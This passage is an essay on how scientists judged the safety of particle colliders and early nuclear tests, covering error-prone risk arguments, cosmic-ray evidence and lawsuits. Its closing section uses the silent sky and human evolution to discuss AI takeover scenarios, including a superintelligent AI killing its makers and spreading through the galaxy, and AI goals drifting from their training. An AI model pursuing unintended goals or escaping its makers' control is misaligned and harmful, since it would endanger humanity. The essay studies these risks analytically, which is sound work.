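Another reply is that people accept minute chances of catastrophe all the time. Discover's *Talking About LHC Safety* argues that nobody refuses to open a jar of tomato sauce because of such a chance, and adds that invisible aliens might just as well destroy us for not switching on the LHC. This reasoning works when there is no particular reason to expect disaster from one choice rather than the other, because the remote possibilities roughly cancel out. It works less well for colliders, because physicists had described specific ways that running one could cause a disaster, but none that leaving it off could.

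### When the argument itself is wrong

Kent's calculation assumes the bounds are correct. In his companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he added that nobody can derive a bound from data alone. Anyone who claims a bound of one in a hundred million must be at least that sure of every assumption behind it. Scientists are rarely that sure of anything, and ordinary research doesn't require it.

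The physicist Sean Carroll nevertheless put the chance that the LHC would make an Earth-swallowing black hole at a decimal point followed by more than twenty zeros and a one, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe*. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* why nobody should take such a figure literally. It gives the probability of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X stand for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument. The probability we want is

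P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at 10⁻²⁰. Suppose also that the argument has one chance in a thousand of being unsound, and that if it is unsound, the disaster has one chance in a thousand of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻²⁰ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The report's own figure has almost no effect on this estimate, which would still be about one in a million if the report had put the risk at 10⁻³⁰. For 10⁻²⁰ to be roughly right, the chance of disaster if the argument fails would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁷, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could know that.

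A flaw in an argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than stated. For a moderate risk, the two possibilities might balance, but a risk of 10⁻²⁰ can hardly be any lower, so almost any doubt raises the estimate. Ord and his co-authors applied the same reasoning to their own paper. Even if they had a 90% chance of being wrong, the remaining 10% chance that they were right would keep the estimate near 10⁻⁷.

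### How often arguments fail

An argument of this kind can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. The chance that it is sound is therefore

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

*Probing the Improbable* gives examples of each kind of failure. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate the planet's age at 20 to 40 million years, which was far too low because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors occur even when lives are at stake, and hospitals get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in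 about 11% of their statistical results.

The best available measure of error in whole papers is how often journals retract them. One study of biomedical research found a raw rate of about 6 in 100,000, but estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. The rate may be lower in physics than in medicine. But the supernova argument of Dar and colleagues has around 30 steps. Even if each had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong would be 0.3%, which is 150,000 times the bound they derived.

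The collider literature contains many errors, including some in the RHIC panel's figures for gravity and vacuum decay. Kent's paper originally mistakenly doubled the weakest lunar bound. The correction adds that no lunar bound on the same assumptions could be better than 1 in 36,788, but his own figures give about 1 in 270,000. None of these errors changes a conclusion. A high rate of error therefore does not by itself imply a high risk, because most errors don't change the danger.

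The changes in the safety argument about black holes were more serious. Science 2.0 recounts how physicists said in 1999 that no foreseeable accelerator could make one, in 2003 that any black hole would evaporate at once, and in 2008 that astronomical evidence ruled out the danger. New theories of gravity undermined the 1999 claim two years after it was made. Nearly all physicists still expect such black holes to evaporate, so the 2008 argument added to the 2003 one without refuting it.

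Johnson, the law professor who queried Kent's figures, suggests in *The Black Hole Case* that courts look for credulity, neglect and bias in the people behind an argument, as well as for defective theory and faulty work. According to Physics World, he thinks judges could weigh these human factors without having to evaluate the physics. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he warns that institutions can protect an experiment from challenge by how they frame the question of risk. No court had tested his approach on the LHC by 2009, because the lawsuits had failed on jurisdiction before any judge considered the merits.

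In *Unknown unknowns*, the philosopher Crease (2016) objects to arguments that rely on what we might not know. He separates established probabilities, such as those of coin tosses and human mortality, from "fictive" ones, which rest on unproven principles and have no record of outcomes, and he considers it folly to act on the fictive kind. This is a fair objection to anyone who offers only the possibility of surprise. But a probability of 10⁻²⁰ for a disaster that has never happened is also fictive by his definition, so his distinction gives no reason to rely on that figure.

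### The verdict on the LHC

*Probing the Improbable* applies the formula to the LHC by working backwards from an acceptable number of expected deaths. With a world population of 6.5 billion, limiting expected deaths to 1,000 requires P(X | not A) × P(not A) to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety case had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster if it were unsound would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and his co-authors thought it overly bold to assume a value that low without a substantial argument. They concluded that CERN's 2008 review should not be the last word, and called for further work by people from several disciplines.

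The 0.15% limit may be easier to meet than they implied. If the argument from dense stars failed, a disaster would still require gravity to become strong within the LHC's reach, the right number of extra dimensions, black holes that never evaporate, and black holes that nevertheless lose their charge. If each of these four conditions independently had a 10% chance, the chance of all four would be 0.01%, well below the limit. But that limit allows 1,000 expected deaths, which is generous. If Kent is right that the number should be below one, the chance of disaster if the argument failed would have to be below 1.5 in a million, and 0.01% is 100 in a million.

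RHIC's 25 years without a disaster do not establish how small its risk was. Even if the risk had been 1 in 100,000, the weakest lunar bound, RHIC would almost certainly have finished safely.

### How much independent arguments help

A second argument makes the conclusion more reliable if it can fail only for different reasons from the first. Three independent arguments, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, have a one-in-a-billion chance of all being wrong. But if all three also share an assumption that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is about one in 10,000, and adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption can't bring it below that.

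*Probing the Improbable* praises Giddings and Mangano for arranging their case against dangerous black holes in layers: evaporation first, then the trapping of charged holes in the Earth and the Sun, then dense stars. Evaporation and the loss of charge depend on similar quantum effects, which helps the argument. If a mistake about those effects meant that black holes neither evaporated nor lost their charge, the Earth and the Sun would trap them, and the survival of both bodies would still be evidence that such holes are not dangerous.

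The bounds from white dwarfs and neutron stars are not fully independent, because both rely on the same theory of how a small black hole absorbs matter and the same assumption about the lightest black hole that can form. Using both kinds of star protects the argument against mistakes about stopping power or the makeup of cosmic rays, but not against a basic mistake about how black holes grow.

For strangelets, the bounds from the Moon and from supernovae mostly rest on different assumptions, so one could hold even if the other failed. But the strongest versions of both treat iron as a substitute for gold. Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, gave a physical reason why that might be wrong, which is that strangelets might be stable only above about 300 nucleons. Two gold nuclei contain 394 nucleons, but two iron nuclei contain only 112, so no number of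 iron collisions could then show whether gold collisions are safe. The best lunar bound and the 10⁻²¹ bound from supernovae would both fail, leaving the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ that Dar and colleagues derived from heavier nuclei.

In that case, the theoretical argument for safety is strong, because each added nucleon makes a strangelet tens or hundreds of times rarer, and a collider could not realistically produce one with 300. But Calogero doubted that the theoretical arguments were independent of one another. A large strangelet's stability, charge and chance of forming all depend on how hundreds of quarks behave together, which nobody can calculate reliably, so a single unexpected feature of that behavior could make all three estimates wrong.

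He also distinguished probability that measures our ignorance of a fact, such as whether negative strangelets can exist, from probability that describes chance, such as whether a given collision makes one. The chance would remain even if we knew the laws of physics completely. He called it fallacious to multiply a probability from theory by one from observation. Kent urges caution because the observational bounds themselves rely on theory. If theory is wrong about strangelets, it may also be wrong about how they slow down and break up in lunar soil. Multiplying the probabilities is safe only if the observational bound holds just as firmly when the theory is wrong.

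To find such shared mistakes, Calogero proposed using two teams, a blue team to assess the danger objectively and a red team to try its hardest to show that the experiment was dangerous. *Probing the Improbable* recommends the same procedure, as well as independently repeating the calculations, and suggests that such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several powers of ten. As of 2001, Calogero knew of no collider review that had really worked this way. Kent wrote his list of loopholes in the strangelet bounds as a red-team contribution.

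## Why evidence from nature was wanted in addition to theory

Physicists had a theoretical argument against each of the feared disasters, and many thought that was enough. Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson disagreed in a *Nature* commentary in December 1999. They went through the steps of the strangelet scenario and objected that repeating the word "unlikely" could not settle fears of a total disaster. They were reassured instead by the evidence from cosmic rays.

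The safety reviews support the conclusion that evidence from nature persuaded people where theory could not, but only for some of the fears.

### What the reviewers relied on

The RHIC panel (Jaffe and colleagues) came closest to this view on vacuum decay. It relied on cosmic rays because physicists knew too little about forces at higher energies to derive a firm bound from theory. For black holes, the panel relied on theory alone.

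For strangelets, the panel used both theory and evidence from nature, but its emphasis shifted toward theory between its two reports. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) quotes the first report as saying that the disasters were "firmly excluded by existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both". The panel revised the report after critics challenged its bounds. The published version relies on "compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws" and mentions observations as additional support. It also states that the evidence from the Moon and the stars is not "central to the argument for safety at RHIC", and that no purely empirical limit on strangelets is totally satisfactory.

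The panel gave two reasons for this ranking. A disaster would require several independent theoretical arguments to fail at once. The theory of quarks is hard to calculate with, but the panel trusted it wherever it indicated a safety margin of many powers of ten. Also, an assumption that invalidates a bound does not increase the danger. If strangelets form only at rest relative to the debris, the Moon's survival is not evidence about RHIC's safety, but a gold collision is no more likely to make one than before. This is true, but it will not reassure people who distrust the theory, because they have only the bound to rely on.

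CERN's 2008 review relied more on evidence from nature. Ellis and colleagues describe their method as "empirical reasoning using experimental observations", and Giddings and Mangano, whose work they relied on, deliberately assumed that the accepted theory of black holes was false. By then, theories with extra dimensions had overturned the estimate that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, so there was more reason to want evidence in addition to theory.

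### Reasons to trust natural evidence more

A theoretical argument depends on a description of what happens inside the collision, where any unknown physics would be. A natural experiment can do without that description. Ideally it needs only the number of cosmic rays, the age of the target and the way particles slow down in matter, all of which people can measure or test.

Vacuum decay comes close to this ideal, but strangelets do not. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that they needed a model of how strangelets form, travel and decay to get any bound from the Moon or the stars. They also defended the lunar bound with a theoretical argument about how collisions work. In very energetic collisions, physicists expect particle production to be roughly even over a wide middle range of speeds. Jaffe and colleagues said that if strangelets appeared at exactly one speed in that range, that speed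 would be special, which would violate the principle of relativity. The argument may well be right, but the lunar bound is only as reliable as it is.

Natural evidence might also protect against dangers that nobody has thought of, since theory can exclude only what somebody has described. Ellis and colleagues suggested that their method could be extended to other exotic phenomena that might cause concern in future. For example, the 1999 panel did not consider the black holes that extra dimensions would allow. The survival of the Earth and the Sun was already evidence against the charged ones, but neutral ones would have passed straight through both, so Giddings and Mangano had to look for denser stars. Natural evidence covers an unforeseen danger only if its products would have stopped somewhere and done visible damage, and nobody can check that until someone has described the danger.

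Cosmic rays also test only the collisions, not the machine around them. *The Black Hole Case*, Eric Johnson's law article, describes a fear that the LHC's liquid helium coolant might explode in a "bosenova" and destroy part of Switzerland and France. Two CERN theorists replied that physicists had seen this effect only in rubidium, which is too different from helium. They had to argue from theory because stars contain no magnets cooled by liquid helium. Soon after the first beam in September 2008, a faulty electrical connection punctured the helium enclosure. The accident, which was not a bosenova, tore part of the collider from its anchors in the concrete floor and delayed the first collisions by more than a year.

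Another attraction is that outsiders can follow the simplest version of the argument, which is that cosmic rays have already produced similar collisions and "the planet still exists", as Ellis and colleagues put it. But this version fails for neutral black holes, and the version that works is much harder to follow. According to Johnson, John Ellis seemed to think that the paper by Giddings and Mangano might be too difficult even for physicists trained in other fields.

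Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge who wrote a book about catastrophic risks, shows how far a careful outsider can get. He rightly suspected that cosmic rays hitting the Moon were not equivalent to collisions in RHIC, but he gave the wrong reason. The Harvard Crimson reports his objection that a cosmic ray would scatter the nuclei it struck, so they would be less likely to clump together than nuclei that meet head-on in RHIC. As stated, this is wrong, because for the same centre-of-mass energy the nuclei scatter in the same way relative to one another, whichever of them was moving beforehand. The difference is how fast the debris as a whole travels through the Moon.

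Finally, natural evidence might depend less on people with a stake in the collider. The astronomers who measured the white dwarfs had no stake in whether the LHC ran. Johnson sees a drawback in this, because the astronomers might have taken more care if they had known that someone would base a safety case on their figures. He notes that Giddings and Mangano cite a single paper from 2007 for five of their eight stars.

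People with a stake also interpreted the data. Mangano worked at CERN, and CERN had approved Giddings for a visiting position before they began their work. The RHIC panel had to decide which collisions on the Moon were similar enough to count, and its bound depended heavily on that choice. But the numbers were public and the arithmetic was short, so Kent, who had no part in the collider, could redo it and show that the panel had claimed too much. Being open to this kind of outside check seems to me a more solid advantage than freedom from judgement.

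### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs had to rely on calculation, without evidence from nature. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a bomb would set off nuclear reactions in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Lightning and large meteors heat air to tens of thousands of degrees, but a bomb reaches tens of millions, so the atmosphere's past survival was little evidence that it would survive a bomb.

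Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first explosions. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy, which could heat the air around them and make the reaction spread. But the electrons in such hot air also radiate energy away. The fire can sustain itself only if

energy gained from fusion > energy lost as radiation.

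The report assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than anyone had reason to believe, and still found that energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

The three physicists were worried because the ratio of energy losses to energy gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, reaching a low of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. Only a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres could heat the air that much, and even then they expected ignition to be impossible because electrons would lose further energy to light. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation.

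In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed part of the bomb project. He told her that it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. By her account, he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. The three-in-a-million figure is the best-known number in this story, but it is not in the report.

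Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, remembered no such risk. In a 1991 interview, quoted by the user undefined314 on an online physics forum, he said that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". The 1946 report compares gains with losses but gives no probability, and it is hard to see how anyone could have derived three in a million from it. The figure is probably better evidence of the risk Compton would have tolerated than of any calculation.

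Theory was convincing enough for the first test to go ahead in July 1945. But when the flash lasted longer than he expected, James Conant, a chemist and one of the project's senior administrators, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Castle Bravo and the size of a margin

The Castle Bravo test of 1954 showed how wrong the weapons designers could be, releasing about three times the energy they expected. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6, the isotope they were counting on as fuel, and they had treated the rest, lithium-7, as almost inert. But fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 and produced more fuel for the fusion reaction. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the explosion trapped scientists in their bunkers, and fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat outside the closed area and killed one of its crew. Castle Romeo, a later test in the same series,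 yielded 11 megatons, three times the prediction, because of the same mistake.

An error of a factor of three would exceed a safety factor of 1.6. The two quantities are not directly comparable, and the atmosphere's margin was far larger at any temperature a real bomb could produce. But Castle Bravo supports the RHIC panel's rule of trusting theory only when the margin is many powers of ten. If the chance of making a strangelet is one in 10⁴⁶ per collision, tripling it still leaves it negligible.

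A wide margin gives much less protection if the theory is wrong, as it would be about black holes if space had extra dimensions. Natural evidence is most valuable against such mistakes, because cosmic rays follow the true laws of gravity even if no one has discovered them.

### The lawsuits

Opponents of the LHC took both kinds of argument to court, but no judge ruled on the physics. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to require an environmental impact statement from the US government, which had helped pay for the collider. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in 2008 because the government's share in the project was too small to give her jurisdiction. She nonetheless wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because a speculative fear of harm did not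 give Wagner the right to sue.

European courts were no more receptive. A Swiss court dismissed a case because CERN has immunity there by treaty, and the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to halt the start-up, without giving reasons. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closest to addressing the theory, holding in 2010 that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough to support a complaint, however large the feared damage.

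### How a judge could weigh the claims

*The Black Hole Case* examines what a judge should do if a court ever accepted jurisdiction over such a case. American courts can order a temporary halt if the plaintiffs raise "serious questions" and would suffer far more from a wrong decision than the defendants would. Losing the planet is worse than delaying an experiment, so the ruling would depend on whether the question is serious. A judge might have to decide that within ten days, without being able to follow the physics.

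The usual ways of sorting good expert evidence from bad don't help much in judging whether a collider is safe. Courts ask whether a theory can be tested and whether other scientists accept it. Testing a theory that the collider is safe means running it, and the other scientists are mostly particle physicists, whose field depends on the machine.

Johnson also tried weighing costs against benefits, starting from Posner's figures for RHIC. Posner valued humanity at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting, and assumed a one-in-a-million chance of disaster over ten years. With benefits of $2.1 billion and costs of $1.7 billion, the result is

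$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (10⁻⁶ × $500 trillion) = −$100 million.

Johnson replaced Posner's guesses about the value of a life and of RHIC's discoveries with slightly different ones and got a gain of $1.1 billion. (He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future generations, but including it would still leave a gain of about $950 million.) The method can't settle the matter because small changes in the guesses change the result so much.

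He did find one precedent that would favour the plaintiffs. During the Second World War, a railway in Kentucky sued to stop a coal company from removing the pillars of a mine under a mountainside. The trial judge refused, because a landslide would kill people only if it coincided with a passing train. In 1946 the appeals court reversed him and declared that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would also close the railway, because running trains carries some risk of killing people.

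Johnson proposed that judges examine the people and the process instead of the equations. He wanted them to ask how new the underlying theory is, how many assumptions the argument rests on, whether colleagues could dissent without harming their careers, and who gains from the conclusion. Judges could learn much of this from sworn testimony and internal documents. He thought a disaster was very unlikely, and he took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC.

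His main evidence against CERN is that its case kept changing. He says physicists "quietly abandoned" each argument about black holes when problems with it emerged. This is unfair to the argument that black holes would evaporate. In 2004 William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold did call the radiation of real black holes an open question. But Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate, and CERN still expected them to in its 2008 review.

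Johnson has a stronger point about CERN's language, which became more certain although the evidence was no stronger. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance". The safety review that drew on their paper found "no conceivable danger", and the committee that endorsed the review wrote that it excluded "any possibility" of danger.

A judge who applied his tests might trust the argument from white dwarfs less than Hawking's theory, which physicists had accepted for thirty years, because the white dwarf argument was the newest and most complicated part of CERN's case and relied on the most assumptions. Yet it was included to show that the public would be safe even if Hawking was wrong. The tests can suggest how likely an argument is to fail, but a judge would also need to know how likely a disaster would be if it did, and estimating that requires physics.

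### What the public made of it

There is little evidence about which argument persuaded the public. In September 1999 the news site MSNBC polled its readers about RHIC. At one point in the voting, 60% called it valuable science with negligible risks and 22% found the risks worrisome. The voters were self-selected, so the figures are weak evidence of what anyone else thought. Johnson reports that Ellis told CERN staff in August 2008 about another poll, in which most people thought the LHC was not worth the risk. Neither poll seems to have asked about the cosmic-ray argument.

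Physicists expected the evidence from nature to persuade people. Wilczek put it first in his reply to *Scientific American*, and Jaffe used it with reporters in 1999, although their panel's final report ranked it below theory. Ellis had less faith in arguments of any kind. He told his colleagues at CERN that the way to end the dispute was to get the LHC working, and that within weeks everyone would know the safety review was right. Johnson objected that a trapped black hole could grow unnoticed for a very long time, so an uneventful start would not show that the LHC was safe.

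## The silent sky and human evolution as natural experiments on AI

Cosmic rays had already caused collisions like those in colliders, so physicists could check whether the Moon and the stars had survived them. A few writers have looked for comparable evidence about artificial intelligence. The fear is that an AI more capable than people would pursue goals its makers never intended, and would destroy or displace humanity. One possible source of evidence is other planets, where civilisations may already have built such an AI. If they have, astronomers might be able to see what became of them. The other is human evolution, because natural selection has produced one general intelligence, our own, through a process somewhat like the way developers train AI.

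### A filter ahead of us

Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and many of their planets are far older than the Earth, yet nobody has found any trace of another civilisation. The economist Robin Hanson called whatever stops lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that others can see the "great filter". The filter may be behind us, for instance because life hardly ever begins, or it may be ahead, because civilisations at our stage nearly always perish before they spread. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hoped that Mars would turn out to be lifeless, because traces of life there would suggest that life begins easily, which would make a filter ahead of us more likely. His list of disasters that might lie ahead includes destructive AI and high-energy physics experiments.

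Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, raised the possibility that AI is the filter, and Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, attached numbers to it. Garrett assumes that other civilisations arise in our galaxy and develop AI early on. AI could overtake its makers within decades, he argues, while a self-sustaining settlement on a second planet might take centuries, so disaster would strike while everyone still lived in one place. That would limit a technological civilisation to a lifetime L of about 100 to 200 years. He puts this into the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of detectable civilisations in the galaxy at any one time:

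N = (suitable planets formed per year) × (fraction that develop a detectable civilisation) × L.

He takes 0.1 for the first factor, which astronomers know fairly well, and an optimistic 0.1 for the second. N is then about 0.01L, or one or two civilisations, and present telescopes would have little chance of finding so few.

This value fits the silence, but so do many others. If only one suitable planet in a million developed a civilisation, a lifetime of ten million years would also give N = 1.

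### Where the machines would be

Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilisation. AI in control of weapons might escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Or a superintelligent AI might kill its makers, for example with an engineered virus, and continue without them. The second doesn't explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, because an AI that outlived its makers could spread through the galaxy. Garrett points out that machines would be especially well suited to space travel.

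Bostrom describes a probe that mines raw materials wherever it lands and uses them to build copies of itself. At a tenth of the speed of light, such probes could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, and at a hundredth within about twenty million. Some planets formed billions of years before Earth. Robin Hanson therefore remarked that the disaster ahead can't be a hostile superintelligence, "because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis's essay *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* builds on this remark ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI").

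By this reasoning, a collider disaster would explain the silence better than an AI takeover. A strangelet or black hole that consumed its makers' planet would leave a dark body too small to see from Earth. One commenter on Lewis's essay suggests that every civilisation tries a physics experiment that wrecks its planet, though the bounds from cosmic rays count against this. An expanding AI would be more visible, like a slow version of vacuum decay. If bubbles of new vacuum grew at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, astronomers would see them disturbing the stars long before one reached Earth.

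An AI could still kill its makers and leave no trace. *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that most hostile AIs might be unstable. An AI's goals might contradict each other, or stop making sense as it learned more about the world, causing it to break down before it got far. Martin Rees, who counted cosmic-ray collisions with Piet Hut in 1983, offered another explanation with Mario Livio in *Scientific American* in 2024. They argued that machine intelligence will not be a product of natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all".

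Walton, in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, finds it contrived that an AI aggressive enough to wipe out its makers would then not spread into space. He also doubts that spreading machines could escape natural selection. No signal travels faster than light, so copies in distant parts of the galaxy could not keep each other identical. Each would have to adapt to local materials and energy, so the copies would begin to differ and compete.

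*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming aggression. An AI that valued knowledge, or wanted to reduce the risk of extinction, would have reason to send out at least a few probes or archives. Current searches might miss such machines, so an empty-looking sky does not prove that nothing has spread.

### How many civilisations have tried

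Any mechanism that explains the silence has to work almost without exception, because a single expanding civilisation could fill the galaxy. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, note that even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, this would do little to explain the silence.

The number of exceptions the silence allows depends on how many civilisations there have been. Garrett's figures imply a new one every hundred years, or 50 million over the past five billion years. If none of them or their machines ever spread visibly, the rule of 3 for null results puts the chance that a civilisation leads to a visible expansion below 3 in 50 million. Less optimistic assumptions give fewer trials and a weaker bound:

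| Fraction of suitable planets that develop a civilisation | Civilisations in our galaxy over five billion years | Bound on the chance that one leads to visible expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 million | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Probably none (0.05 on average) | None |

Even the first row does not bound the danger from AI. It puts equally tight limits on how often machines take over and spread and how often a civilisation keeps control of its AI and spreads by itself. It does not limit how often AI destroys everyone and then breaks down. Lewis pointed out that the more confident people are that the filter lies ahead, the less they should expect a hostile, expanding AI to be the main danger, and that those who do think it is the main danger should conclude that civilisations like ours have been very rare.

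Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Sandberg and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Probing the Improbable*, use a toy example to show how badly a single best guess can mislead. Suppose the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion, or an average of 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws make the product tiny.

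The real factors are far more uncertain than that. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate at which life begins vary with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. The average value of N is then 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. Before taking the silence into account, they put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52%, and in the observable universe at 38%. The silence raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%, depending on which observations are included. The failure to hear radio signals from nearby stars changes these figures little, but the absence of any settlement of the galaxy changes them a lot.

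In the same model, the silence is poor evidence about how long civilisations last. It lowers the median estimate of how often life arises by a factor of 7 to 10³⁷, but lowers the median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime by at most a factor of two. The origin of life is so uncertain that it can account for nearly all the silence. The silence would become better evidence about lifetimes if scientists could narrow their uncertainty about the steps that led to us to less than about seven powers of ten.

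The Moon was a far better natural experiment than the silent sky, because the RHIC panel could calculate from measurements how many collisions had happened there. For AI, the number of trials in our galaxy might be 50 million or zero. Lewis gives the example of a planet that has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing intelligent life, which then has one chance in ten of surviving AI. The sky would look the same if the chance of surviving were nine in ten.

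People have drawn conflicting conclusions from the silent sky. Garrett treats it as a warning that AI may be lethal. Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, suggests that machines never become conscious but remain tools, which stop working once their makers have died out through depopulation. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* treats the silence as reassurance. All three arguments depend on other civilisations having existed.

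### Machines that arrive with their own light

Even if civilisations were common, we might not see the ones whose machines had spread. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models civilisations that expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent others like ours from arising there. We can therefore exist only where no such civilisation has yet arrived.

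Suppose an expansion began at a distance d from here, a time T ago, and has spread at speed s ever since. We can see it if its light has had time to reach us, so that d < cT. It has not displaced us if d > sT. In a universe of fixed size, the share of our past light cone in which an expansion could have begun and be visible today without having reached us is

1 − (s/c)³.

This figure is 99.9% at a tenth of the speed of light and 88% at half the speed of light, so a slow expansion would probably be in view. At 99% of the speed of light it is only 3%, so the expansion would give almost as little warning as vacuum decay. Within our galaxy, machines travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would arrive at most about a hundred years after the light that left with them.

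Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe. Since we see none, they conclude that any such civilisations must be spreading very fast, probably at more than a third of the speed of light. They also calculate that we should expect at least one earlier quiet civilisation in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations go on to expand. The model leaves open what happens to the rest, which might die out or survive without expanding.

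Another commenter on Lewis's essay objected that fast expansion does not solve the puzzle. If civilisations were common and their machines spread at nearly the speed of light, most civilisations would have arisen early, before the galaxy filled up, and ours would be strangely late. Tegmark and Bostrom used the same reasoning to put an upper limit on the rate of vacuum decay of less than one event per billion years in any given region. Machines that used up every planet they reached would also prevent later civilisations from arising, so the same limit should apply to them.

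Hanson and colleagues, by contrast, think we are early. They calculate that if advanced life depends on several very unlikely steps, more than 99% of it should appear after today, much of it around stars that last far longer than the Sun. Expanding civilisations would explain why we are early, because they would prevent later civilisations from appearing. The two conclusions are compatible, since expansions could be rare enough to have spared most planets so far and still fill the universe later. But both concern how often an expansion reaches a given region of space. To estimate from that the chance that a given AI escapes its makers' control, we would need to know how many civilisations built one, and whether the makers were still in charge when the expansion began.

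### What natural selection produced

Human evolution certainly happened, and we can observe its outcome. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors reproduce because sweet fruit was nourishing, and a desire for sex helped because it led to children. But few people ever wanted to spread their genes as such, and when people became able to change the conditions they lived in, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.

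Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this history in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training an AI by rewarding good performance favours whatever internal tendencies lead to that performance, which need not include the goal the developers had in mind. An AI with greater abilities and more options might then satisfy those tendencies in ways that nobody foresaw or wanted.

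It is debatable how badly natural selection failed to align human behavior with spreading genes. Human genes have done extremely well so far, with more than eight billion people alive. The failure would be complete if Dougan is right that depopulation could end humanity, but most people who use contraception also have children.

### Whether AI training resembles selection

The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and the methods that kept its behaviour in line stop working. People who expect it often compare it to how quickly humans outstripped other animals. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this analogy fails.

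Pope thinks that leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn much faster during their lives than selection can change their genes. In his account, the members of a generation go through many billions of steps of learning, all of which is lost when they die, while selection only slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits. Culture allowed people to keep what earlier generations had learned, so knowledge began to accumulate. AI developers have never had to discard that learning. Gradient training, the standard method, calculates how a small change to each of a network's internal numbers would affect its score, then adjusts the numbers accordingly. A later breakthrough therefore couldn't cause a similar leap by preserving learning that used to be lost.

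He also rejects the comparison between our ancestors' world and a training environment. People alive today grew up in the modern world and learned their desires from its rewards, so someone who likes ice cream came to like it by eating it. On this view, AI training is more like the way experience shapes one person's values than the way selection shaped the species. That comparison is less alarming, though children don't always develop the values their parents hoped for.

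*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, calls his account of evolutionary history misleading. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their elders, and songbirds learn songs, yet neither built a civilisation, so passing on learning cannot fully explain the human leap. If we don't know what else was needed, we can't be sure whether AI training provides it.

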